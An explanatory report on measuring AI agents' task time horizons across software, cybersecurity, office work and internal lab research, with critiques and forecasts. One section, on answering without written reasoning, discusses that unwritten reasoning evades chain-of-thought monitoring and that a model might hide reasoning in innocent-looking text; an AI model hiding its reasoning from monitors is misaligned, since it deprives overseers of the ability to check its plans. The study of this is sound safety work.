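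The researchers often found planning errors and forgotten instructions in the failed runs they examined. One web agent applied a filter for new products and, many pages later, put a refurbished one in the cart. A long task gives an agent more time to forget such a condition, but it may also have more conditions to remember from the start. The study's success rates can't separate these causes, because they record only whether the whole task succeeded. Scoring the first subtask in both the short and long versions, as Zhao did with the arithmetic steps, would show how much harder the long tasks were from the beginning.

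## Horizons in other fields and without timed people

Nearly all the horizons described so far come from software tasks. David Rein gave AXRP three reasons for METR's choice. The risks that worry METR most depend on AI systems being good at programming, cybersecurity and AI research. Code is also much easier to check with a program than creative fiction is. Finally, developers were already concentrating on these fields, so METR would be measuring something close to what developers were trying to improve.

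The last reason is also an objection, since AI may be much worse at work that developers have neglected. Rein accepted this, but thought developers could apply the methods behind the progress in software to other work fairly easily if those methods were general. Other fields should then have shorter horizons that grow at a similar pace.

### Borrowed benchmarks

In July 2025, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng looked for this pattern for METR, using existing benchmarks in mathematics, science questions, video understanding, computer use, driving and other fields. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) points out that they had to estimate human times using rules of thumb for each benchmark and strong assumptions about how its tasks were structured.

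Anyone who knows how long a benchmark's tasks take people can estimate a model's horizon from its overall score by assuming a slope for the success curve. The estimate is the horizon at which the curve predicts that score. Suppose a third of the tasks take people 1 minute, a third 10 minutes and a third 100 minutes. With a slope of 1, a model with a 10-minute horizon would score 50%, and one with a 100-minute horizon would score 80%. But if the true slope is 0.5, a score of 80% corresponds to a horizon of almost four and a half hours. A score of 50% gives 10 minutes with either slope, so the assumption matters most for models that do very well or very badly.

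METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields, but very different horizons. The 40- to 100-fold gap between the horizons for software and visual computer use equals three to four years of progress if both double every seven months. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Agents' low completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 show that the gap for computer use was still large in 2026. By contrast, horizons estimated from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, were almost four times as long as METR's in early 2026, with a doubling time of five months.

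### SWE-bench Verified

Even within software, the trend can change with the tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, which people have sorted by how long an engineer would need, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that horizons doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. At those rates, horizons would grow about 37-fold in a year on SWE-bench Verified and about sixfold on METR's tasks.

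METR attributes the faster apparent progress to the way human times were estimated. The annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors hadn't done this, and they took much longer than the estimates on the easiest problems. On harder problems, the estimates were closer to the contractors' times. Weak models mostly solve easy problems, so their horizons came out too short, which made later progress look faster.

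An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the best model's horizon rises from 5 minutes to 60 in a year, a doubling every 102 days. If the easy problems took three times as long as the annotators estimated, the horizon rose only from 15 minutes to 60, a doubling about every 183 days.

The choice of people affects the level even more. On a small set of problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Horizons measured in maintainers' hours would therefore be much shorter. If horizons double every seven months, a factor of 5 to 18 equals 16 to 29 months of progress.

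### Cybersecurity

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks. In mid-2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes on these tasks, while o3's horizon on software tasks was over an hour and a half.

The human times in *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) came from several sources. For Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, Peters used the first team's solving time for each problem. The first of many strong teams is probably faster than a typical professional, which would make the horizons too short. For another collection, Peters estimated the times with the help of AI. Peters also acknowledged that the models had only one attempt at each task.

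In 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, published a larger study that used seven existing benchmarks and a new data set of 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten professional hackers (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). The models had a budget of two million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's measurements, which use 80% horizons and a similar budget, provide a third estimate.

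| Study | Best horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 6 minutes (50%) | about 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, early 2026 | 3.2 hours (50%) | 5.7 months since 2024, 9.8 months since 2019 |
| AISI, to February 2026 | not given here (80%) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The first two studies found similar growth rates but very different horizons. Going from six minutes to 3.2 hours takes five doublings. The models are about eight months apart, which at Lyptus's doubling time allows only 1.4 doublings and would have raised the horizon to about 16 minutes. The remaining factor of 12 must come mostly from differences in tasks, human times and test conditions, unless progress was much faster than either study estimated.

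Lyptus's estimate rose to 10.5 hours when the model was given more tokens, which is close to METR's 12-hour software horizon for Opus 4.6. The token limit therefore explains some of the apparent gap between cybersecurity and other software work.

AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has few human times for the six longest tasks. AISI still found a doubling time close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's 80% horizons for the same period. The two organizations built their tasks separately, so this agreement is better evidence of a common trend than a reanalysis of METR's data would be.

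Leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5 months, but the estimate is less stable than that range suggests. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated eight months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

### Inferring human time from AI results

Timing experts is expensive, so Liu and colleagues tried to infer how long tasks take people from how well AI models do on them. Their method, BRIDGE, starts with a table of which models solved which tasks across several benchmarks, including METR's. About half of the possible combinations of model and task have a result. The researchers then fit this formula:

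chance of success = logistic(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

This is item response theory again, but each task also has a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The method estimates all of these numbers from the table, without human times.

Liu and colleagues then converted difficulty into hours by fitting a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time for METR's 170 tasks. Difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26. A task three units harder than a 10-minute task should therefore take people almost two hours. A model has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability, so the same line also converts a model's ability into a 50% horizon.

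Liu and colleagues checked the converted times on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, these times rose with the annotators' categories. On Cybench, 92% of them were within a factor of two of the first team's time. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated the times from the task descriptions much less accurately, and their estimates for Cybench were consistently too high.

The Cybench result leaves out every task that no model solved, because the method can't place such tasks reliably. The predictions would probably be worst for those tasks, which are probably also the ones that matter most for the next generation of models. Still, the close match suggests that the first teams' times aren't far from METR's scale, at least for the problems models can solve, so fast competitors are unlikely to be the main reason for Peters's six-minute horizon.

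BRIDGE estimates that task horizons double about every six months, which is close to METR's long-run figure. It puts the best model's horizon at roughly two hours, although METR had measured nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which BRIDGE ranks above Gemini 3 Pro.

Liu and colleagues go too far in describing the doubling time as independent support for METR's trend. METR's human times set the scale, and the argument for a straight line assumes that METR's horizons grow exponentially. BRIDGE does show that results from other benchmarks are broadly consistent with the trend.

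The method also can't identify tasks that are quick for people but hard for AI. If models fail a two-minute errand as often as they fail a two-hour programming task, BRIDGE will estimate that the errand takes people two hours. It works best for filling gaps between similar tasks.

### Predicting METR's next measurement

Another shortcut is to predict a model's METR horizon from its scores on other benchmarks, without using human times for individual tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. The score has no unit, but it correlates with METR's horizons, so a forecaster can use models that have both to convert one into the other.

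One forecaster did this in February 2026, before METR had published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the index, recalculated each model's score and fitted a line to the logarithm of METR's horizons for eight models from 2025. The first estimate for Opus 4.6 was far higher than for GPT-5.3 Codex, mainly because Opus had a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The forecaster suspected that the companies had published their most flattering results, and lowered the guess for Opus to 8.7 hours, compared with the 7.9 hours that followers on Twitter had guessed.

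METR then measured about 12 hours. Both guesses were too low, but they were well inside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This was an easy test to pass, because the interval would also have included a guess of 50 hours.

The method was also sensitive to new data. When Google published scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the index's difficulty estimate for the puzzles turned out to be too high, and the revised estimates put GPT-5.3 Codex slightly ahead of Opus. A forecast like this can roughly predict a new model's result, but it is a poor way to rank two models with similar results.

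### Answering without written reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of dangerous plans. Reasoning that a model never writes down is much harder to monitor, so *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measures how much models can do without a chain of thought.

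Ward and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, knowledge, tool use and other skills. They used prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from reasoning in writing before answering. Some benchmarks came with human completion times, and the researchers ran small trials to measure them for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest from examples.

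GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. Horizons had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (interval 167 to 691 days), much more slowly than on METR's software tasks. The two trends separated after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues attribute the separation to written reasoning, which they think accounts for most of the gains since then.

They also measured difficulty without human times. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted each question eight times with written reasoning, and the researchers took the fewest tokens it used in a correct answer as the question's length. By this measure, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days, so the slow growth doesn't depend on the estimated human times. However, the researchers had to drop every question that o3-mini never solved.

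Three minutes is probably an underestimate of what models could do. Models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when they have to answer at once, and a model might learn to hide reasoning in text that looks innocent. But some benchmarks test factual recall, so part of the measured ability is memory. The study estimates how much reasoning models could hide, but doesn't show that they hide any.

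### Quick for people, hard for AI

All these methods assume tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. A reader of the study's LessWrong version gave a counterexample. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 can't reliably count down from a number below 100 while replacing the multiples of seven with another word. Most adults could do that in far less than three minutes.

*Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives examples of short tasks that AI systems often fail and long tasks that they do quickly. When the essay appeared, the best systems scored a little over 40% on the two-minute tasks of the original OSWorld benchmark, where people succeeded about 73% of the time. But AI systems could already find information quickly in texts that would take most people days to read. The same model would therefore have a short horizon on a suite with many computer errands and a very long one on a suite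 with many long documents.

Sometimes the relationship between human time and success is so weak that a horizon means little. METR found a low correlation when it extended its analysis to video understanding, and concluded that the measure wasn't sound there. Nguyen and Fithian explain that one model can have a much longer horizon than another even when its success rate is hardly higher at any task length, so the difference in hours greatly exaggerates the difference in ability.

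In ordinary office work, AI success may fall only slightly as tasks get longer. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers to text-based tasks from across the US labor market. Workers with experience of each task judged whether a manager would accept the answer without edits and said how long the task takes people. The odds of success fell by a factor of only 1.3 when tasks were ten times longer, whereas on METR's suite, with a slope of 0.6, the factor would be 4.

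Mertens and colleagues rated the answers against three standards. Their fitted curves, which pool the results of 41 models, imply these horizons:

| Standard | Answers that met it | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | about 100 hours |
| As good as an average worker's | 49.7% | about 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | a fifth of a second |

Lowering the success rate by ten percentage points shortens the horizon from two and a half working weeks to one morning. The third figure is far outside the range of the data. None of the three usefully describes what the models can do.

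A flat curve distorts the doubling time as well. By the formula for the success curve:

number of doublings = gain in log odds / (slope × ln 2)

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% to 70%. The curve for these tasks has a slope of about 0.12, so that gain counts as more than five doublings of the time horizon in 15 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore report a doubling time of 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's. With a slope of 0.6, the same gain would be about one doubling. The failure rate, which doesn't depend on the slope in this way, halved only every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

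Part of the flatness may come from how the data were collected. The workers' reports of task length are less precise than timed attempts, and random errors in human times flatten the curve. The researchers also selected tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that AI would cut the time needed by at least 10%. But older and newer models had nearly the same slope, and the researchers found no significant effect of task length in about half of the job families.

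Similar doubling times in two fields are therefore weak evidence of similar progress unless the success curves also have similar slopes. Comparing METR's software tasks with AISI's hacking tasks works better than comparing either with office work. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting difficulty for AI against human time for each new suite before interpreting its horizons. For robotics, they suggest human time may not be the best scale.

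## Evidence from real work

METR built its tasks so that a program could score them, and it had at least one person complete each task in the first study to confirm that it was possible. Real work usually isn't checked this way before it is assigned, and it may come with vague instructions, depend on a colleague who is away, or turn out to be impossible. METR has tried several times to find out how much these differences matter, and in 2026 OpenAI and Google published results from their own employees' work.

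### Messy tasks

For the first study, METR listed 16 properties that it expected to distinguish real work from its own tasks and to make work harder for agents. One is a limited resource, such as a fixed number of guesses. Another is a chance of more than 20% that a fairly weak professional would make an irreversible mistake in the first half of the task. Two contractors and a researcher recorded which properties each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, and the number of properties was the task's "messiness" score.

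*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so no task in its suite was as messy as an ordinary research project.

Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, compared with what the task's length predicted. At that rate, an agent that succeeded half the time on tasks of average messiness would have a 3% chance at a score of 9 and no chance from 10 upwards. The effect can't stay linear over that range, and messiness explained only a quarter of the variation that task length had left unexplained. But agents would probably do worse on research papers than on METR's tasks.

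The failed runs suggest why. In two of the tasks that were hardest for their length, agents had to work out a hidden function while using queries sparingly, so they couldn't keep trying things until something worked. In another task, the instructions mentioned a manual for a programming interface, but agents usually guessed the commands and opened the manual only after getting an error.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. But in the revised study, success rates on tasks of less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier halves, so the 30% limit can't apply to those short tasks. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, which accounts for some of the low scores.

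The equal improvement in both halves supports METR's trend, since messiness seems to have lowered agents' performance without slowing its growth. However, the comparison only includes tasks with messiness scores up to 8. METR also chose the messiness properties knowing what agents of the time were bad at, so the penalty may be different for later models.

### Whose hour?

Even when a horizon predicts success correctly, its hours may differ from those an employer has in mind. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on five recent issues from METR's code, one of which METR had split in two. The code's maintainers had already fixed these issues as part of their job. They scored each solution by the contractors and by three AI models as if a colleague had submitted it. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it (add it to the project) without changes, 0.75 if it had small blemishes,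 0.25 if it needed changes before merging, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0.02 |

Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files, but no model fully succeeded in 30 runs. The contractors often lacked knowledge of the project's tools and had to ask what they were. The models had this knowledge but had trouble with the larger codebase.

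An hour in METR's horizons is therefore an hour of work by a competent outsider. Dividing by 5 to 18 would turn a 40-hour horizon into about two to eight hours of an insider's time. Witkin thinks insiders are the right comparison, because employers mostly assign work to people they expect to succeed at it. If a job takes a baseliner five hours and a specialist one hour, a five-hour horizon exaggerates how well the agent could replace the specialist. Witkin also suspects that hourly pay gave the baseliners a reason to work slowly. Only the fastest person on each task received a bonus for speed.

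Dividing by 5 to 18 probably overcorrects for long tasks. On all four issues in the table, the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer, whether the maintainer had needed five minutes or 20. The gap looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code than a constant multiple of the maintainer's time. An extra 80 minutes makes a five-minute job 17 times as long, but adds only 3% to a 40-hour job.

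SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern, as its annotators underestimated the time needed mainly for the easiest problems. Contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems that the annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes.

There is more to learn in a larger project, so the extra time on a week-long task is surely more than 80 minutes. METR notes that new engineers often need weeks before they contribute much. Four comparisons can't show the right adjustment for a week-long task, and METR designed its suite's tasks to need little background knowledge. The adjustment matters most when someone uses a horizon to predict how an agent will do in an existing project.

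Checking the agent's work also takes time. Maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to review a solution. If an agent succeeds half the time, a maintainer has to review two attempts for each success, which takes seven minutes. For an issue the maintainer could fix in five, the agent would be a waste of time even if it were free. (Easy issues were quicker to review than the average, so the real comparison is closer.)

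### Code that passes the tests

The maintainers used holistic scoring, which means judging whether a person would accept and use the work. The results depend on who does the scoring. When different maintainers scored the same solutions, the correlation between their scores was about 0.9, but for contractors it was only 0.5 to 0.6. METR's horizons use automatic scoring, which is consistent and cheap but measures only what the tests cover.

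In August 2025, METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken experienced developers an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's solutions passed the developers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its solutions was ready to merge because they had too few tests of their own, incomplete documentation, or poor formatting and code quality.

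METR estimated that bringing a passing solution up to standard would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time a developer needed for the whole task. A developer who took over the agent's code could therefore have saved much of the work, depending on how long it took to understand and check the code. Neither automatic scoring, which gives such code full marks, nor a strict holistic standard, which gives it none, is a good estimate of its value.

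In METR's next, larger comparison, published in March 2026, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for problems from SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers sometimes reject good code, so METR also had the maintainers review human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

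A rejection rate like that can eliminate an agent's 50% horizon, not just halve it. Suppose maintainers reject half of an agent's passing code at every task length. The agent would need to pass the tests every time to have half of its work accepted, so if it failed even occasionally at every length, it would have no 50% horizon, however well it did on the benchmark.

This is an extreme case, and METR's comparison was somewhat unfair to the agents. The agents had one attempt without feedback, whereas a human developer would read the reviewer's comments and submit a revised version. Better instructions might also have prevented some rejections. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate may well be lower now. Still, the result is strong evidence that a SWE-bench score overstates how much of an agent's code a project would accept as it stands.

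### Developers with and without AI

Whether an agent's code is good enough to merge doesn't show whether using the agent saved time, because unmergeable code can still save work and mergeable code can take longer to get from an agent than to write by hand. In early 2025, METR measured AI's effect on working time directly in a randomized trial of 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

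The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons were 29 and 59 minutes in METR's first study. The result is less surprising given that those horizons are based on how long tasks take someone new to the work. An agent that can do a task that takes a newcomer an hour is little help to someone who could do it in ten minutes.

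The trial provides little evidence about present tools, although people still quote it. METR published an update on 24 February 2026, based on a second trial that began in August 2025. Developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, presumably the ones where it would have helped most. A randomized trial is normally the best way to measure such an effect, but it fails if participants withhold the most important tasks, so METR decided to change the experiment's design.

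### Inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe their own employees at work without asking anyone to give up AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
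|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, so a shortage of tokens is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

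OpenAI sorted the tasks by estimated human effort, whereas METR prefers to time people when it can. The success rates are also estimates, and they count only tasks that an agent finishes without human intervention. That requirement makes a large difference, since more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's previous report, from September, had needed at least one intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The unaided rate is the right one to compare with METR's results because METR's agents work alone.

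The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in the September report left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures do the same, the range of possible success rates is wide. For example, if 20% of outcomes were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, their success rate across all tasks would be 37% if every uncertain case was a failure and 57% if every one was a success.

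Google reported less about individual tasks, but its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. The report also found that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

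Agents working alone might still have succeeded at some of the 88% of changes, because a person may step in to save time or to choose between two solutions that would both have worked. Google's figure measures how people and agents divide the work, so it differs from OpenAI's, which is meant to measure whether the agent finished the job.

Outsiders can also estimate human time from finished work. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change that 41 core contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex code. In the second quarter of 2026, a contributor's work for the day would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more on 8% of the days they contributed, up from 2% a year earlier. If the estimates are roughly right, AI must be doing a growing share of the work, because no engineer could do that much in a day unaided. Epoch AI regards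 the estimates only as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The method also can't give a success rate, because it covers only accepted work.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Three days after OpenAI's report, Naam (2026) used the new company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to criticize the practice of judging AI's abilities from METR's chart. Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style 80% horizons and compared these with 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google. For matching models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

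Naam also estimated that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to how benchmarks are built, because a test that a program can score needs clear right and wrong answers, and a lot of real work doesn't have them. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

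OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. The middle of the two-to-four-hour band on a logarithmic scale is 2.8 hours, and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour band is 5.7 hours. Fitting METR's success curve through those two points gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

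The 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. Two points are very few for fitting a curve. Both 80% horizons also lie far below the shorter band, so they depend on the curve having the right shape. The 50% horizons are much closer to the data.

Naam's claim of slow growth depends largely on using the 80% success rate. From March to October, the 80% horizon rose by less than a third, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than the 4.9 months at the upper end of METR's latest interval. Success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks had risen proportionally more than on the shorter ones, which flattened the success curve and limited the rise in the 80% horizon, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's suite.

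An employer who can't easily check the results might reasonably care more about the horizon at an 80% success rate, or at a higher one. But errors in human task times tend to make 80% horizons too short, and OpenAI relies on estimated times, so the true internal horizon is probably somewhat longer than 12 or 16 minutes.

### Which replies hold

The benchmark figures Naam uses are converted from another index rather than measured by METR, which is a fair objection to the exact ratios. METR considered its own 50% horizons unreliable above 16 hours on TH1.1, and an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a far longer 50% horizon.

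The gap doesn't depend on the conversion, however. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is one of the models with a reported 50% horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. That is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes that OpenAI's October figures imply. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's staff may have used several models that month, but even a large error would leave a gap.

Naam also considers whether Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies, which is hard to check because Anthropic has published less detailed data. METR examined some of Anthropic's internal data in November and found that its models were speeding up AI progress, but Anthropic had METR redact the evidence Naam thinks would have been most compelling. A better model at Anthropic can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare the same companies' models on benchmarks and at work.

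The internal success rates are hard to interpret, as critics of the comparison say, because staff choose which tasks to give to agents. This selection could make the gap between the benchmark and the internal results look either too small or too large. If researchers delegate only what they expect an agent to manage, the agents' success rate on all research would be lower than 46%, and the gap would be wider. If they delegate mostly what they find hard or have failed at themselves, the success rate would be higher and the gap narrower.

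The objection is stronger for growth. People who see agents succeed will probably start giving them harder tasks of the same length. The success rate would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability, and the five-month doubling time would be too long. In METR's second developer trial, the choice of tasks similarly hid some of the benefit.

Impossible tasks are a better explanation for at least part of the gap. METR removed them from its suite, but a researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke or to find a bug that isn't in the code. No person could complete those tasks either. If a fifth of assigned tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed at only 80%.

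To see how much this could matter, suppose the same share of tasks was impossible in both of OpenAI's bands. Removing those tasks and refitting the October curve changes the horizons as shown in the table below. The last column assumes that Naam's ratio would shrink in proportion.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Naam's ratio for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 33 |
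| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes | 21 |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes | 12 |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes | 7 |

If a moderate share of the tasks were impossible, the ratio would shrink a lot, but agents would still do much worse at work than on the benchmark. Nobody has published that share. OpenAI could estimate it by having researchers attempt a random sample of the tasks its agents failed.

The last reply is that METR's newer tasks, which cost more to build and run, give success rates closer to OpenAI's. This defends METR more than the chart, because if Naam's explanation is correct, we would expect a smaller gap on more realistic tasks.

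A large gap is also unsurprising given METR's earlier checks. OpenAI's estimates may refer to the hours needed by a researcher who knows the project, while METR's refer to those needed by someone new to it. OpenAI's researchers may also expect work they can use, whereas an automated grader would accept any work that passes its tests. Together with some impossible tasks, these differences could plausibly produce a ratio of 10 or 20 without any measurement error.

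Naam is therefore right that a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can take over 40-hour research jobs, even half the time. The stronger claim that the chart is wrong about progress has much less support. In work that users had not designed as a test, the success rate of OpenAI's agents over seven months doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

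## Extrapolating the trend

To forecast from task horizons, a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates, as Kwa and colleagues did, and extends it. The forecaster then picks a horizon that stands for some ability and reads off the date at which the line gets there. With a constant doubling time, the extended line is:

horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m / doubling time)

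Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Ten months later, in December 2026, the line gives about 32 hours if horizons double every seven months and about 82 hours if they double every 3.6 months. Solving for the date instead gives:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target / starting horizon)

A 12-hour task horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work. The extrapolated line reaches that point after 27 months at the slower pace and 14 months at the faster one.

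If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by one doubling time, however distant the target. An error in the doubling time moves the date further for more distant targets. The 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmarks and work inside OpenAI is about five doublings. It would delay a forecast by 18 months at the fast pace and by almost three years at the slow one, if horizons at work grow as quickly as horizons on benchmarks. Naam thinks they grow more slowly, which would make the delay grow over time.

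Choosing the target involves the most guesswork, because nobody knows what horizon an agent needs to, say, run a research project or replace a supplier. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) use a doubling time of 129 days to ask whether organizations will start building software instead of buying it. They call their projections an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do. Their market evidence is mixed. In one survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functionality with coding agents, but purchased software's share of US investment rose.

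### How the forecasts have done

In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By 5 March she was guessing more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. According to Faisal, the strongest models were at about a working week in November. If that means 40 hours, METR's latest doubling time would bring the figure to about 50 by the end of December. That would be one doubling above Cotra's January median and at least one doubling below her March guess.

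METR changed its task suite between the forecast and the result. The previous suite change alone had raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%, and an error of one doubling is not much larger than that.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, forecast GPT-5's task horizon just before the model came out in August 2025. He started from the 1.5-hour horizon of OpenAI's o3, doubled it to account for the four months since o3's release, and lowered the result slightly to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

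His longer-term forecast was less accurate. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that he had thought horizons might reach eight hours by then, and that GPT-5 made very fast progress look less likely. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. From GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, that pace gives about 5 hours in February 2026 and 15 or 16 in November. METR's figures were about 12 and 40 hours. Some of the difference comes from the change of task suite to TH1.1, on which GPT-5 has a longer horizon. Starting from that horizon, the same pace gives about 7.5 and 24 hours, which puts Greenblatt's forecast only about four months behind.

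He also lowered his probability, from 25% to 15%, that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. Much of that probability depended on a different measure, an 80% horizon of one month. He gave this a 25% chance by the start of 2028, because the horizon would have to double every 96 days. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for the 50% horizon, about 110 days, is much closer to 96 days than to the 170 he expected. But he thought full automation of research engineering would probably come about two years after the one-month mark, and no horizon measurement can test that.

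A single large jump is a poor basis for a forecast. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, one forecaster converted its gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into 2.9 doublings of the task horizon in two months, which implied a horizon of 87 hours. The upper bound of METR's interval for an early version of the model was 55 hours.

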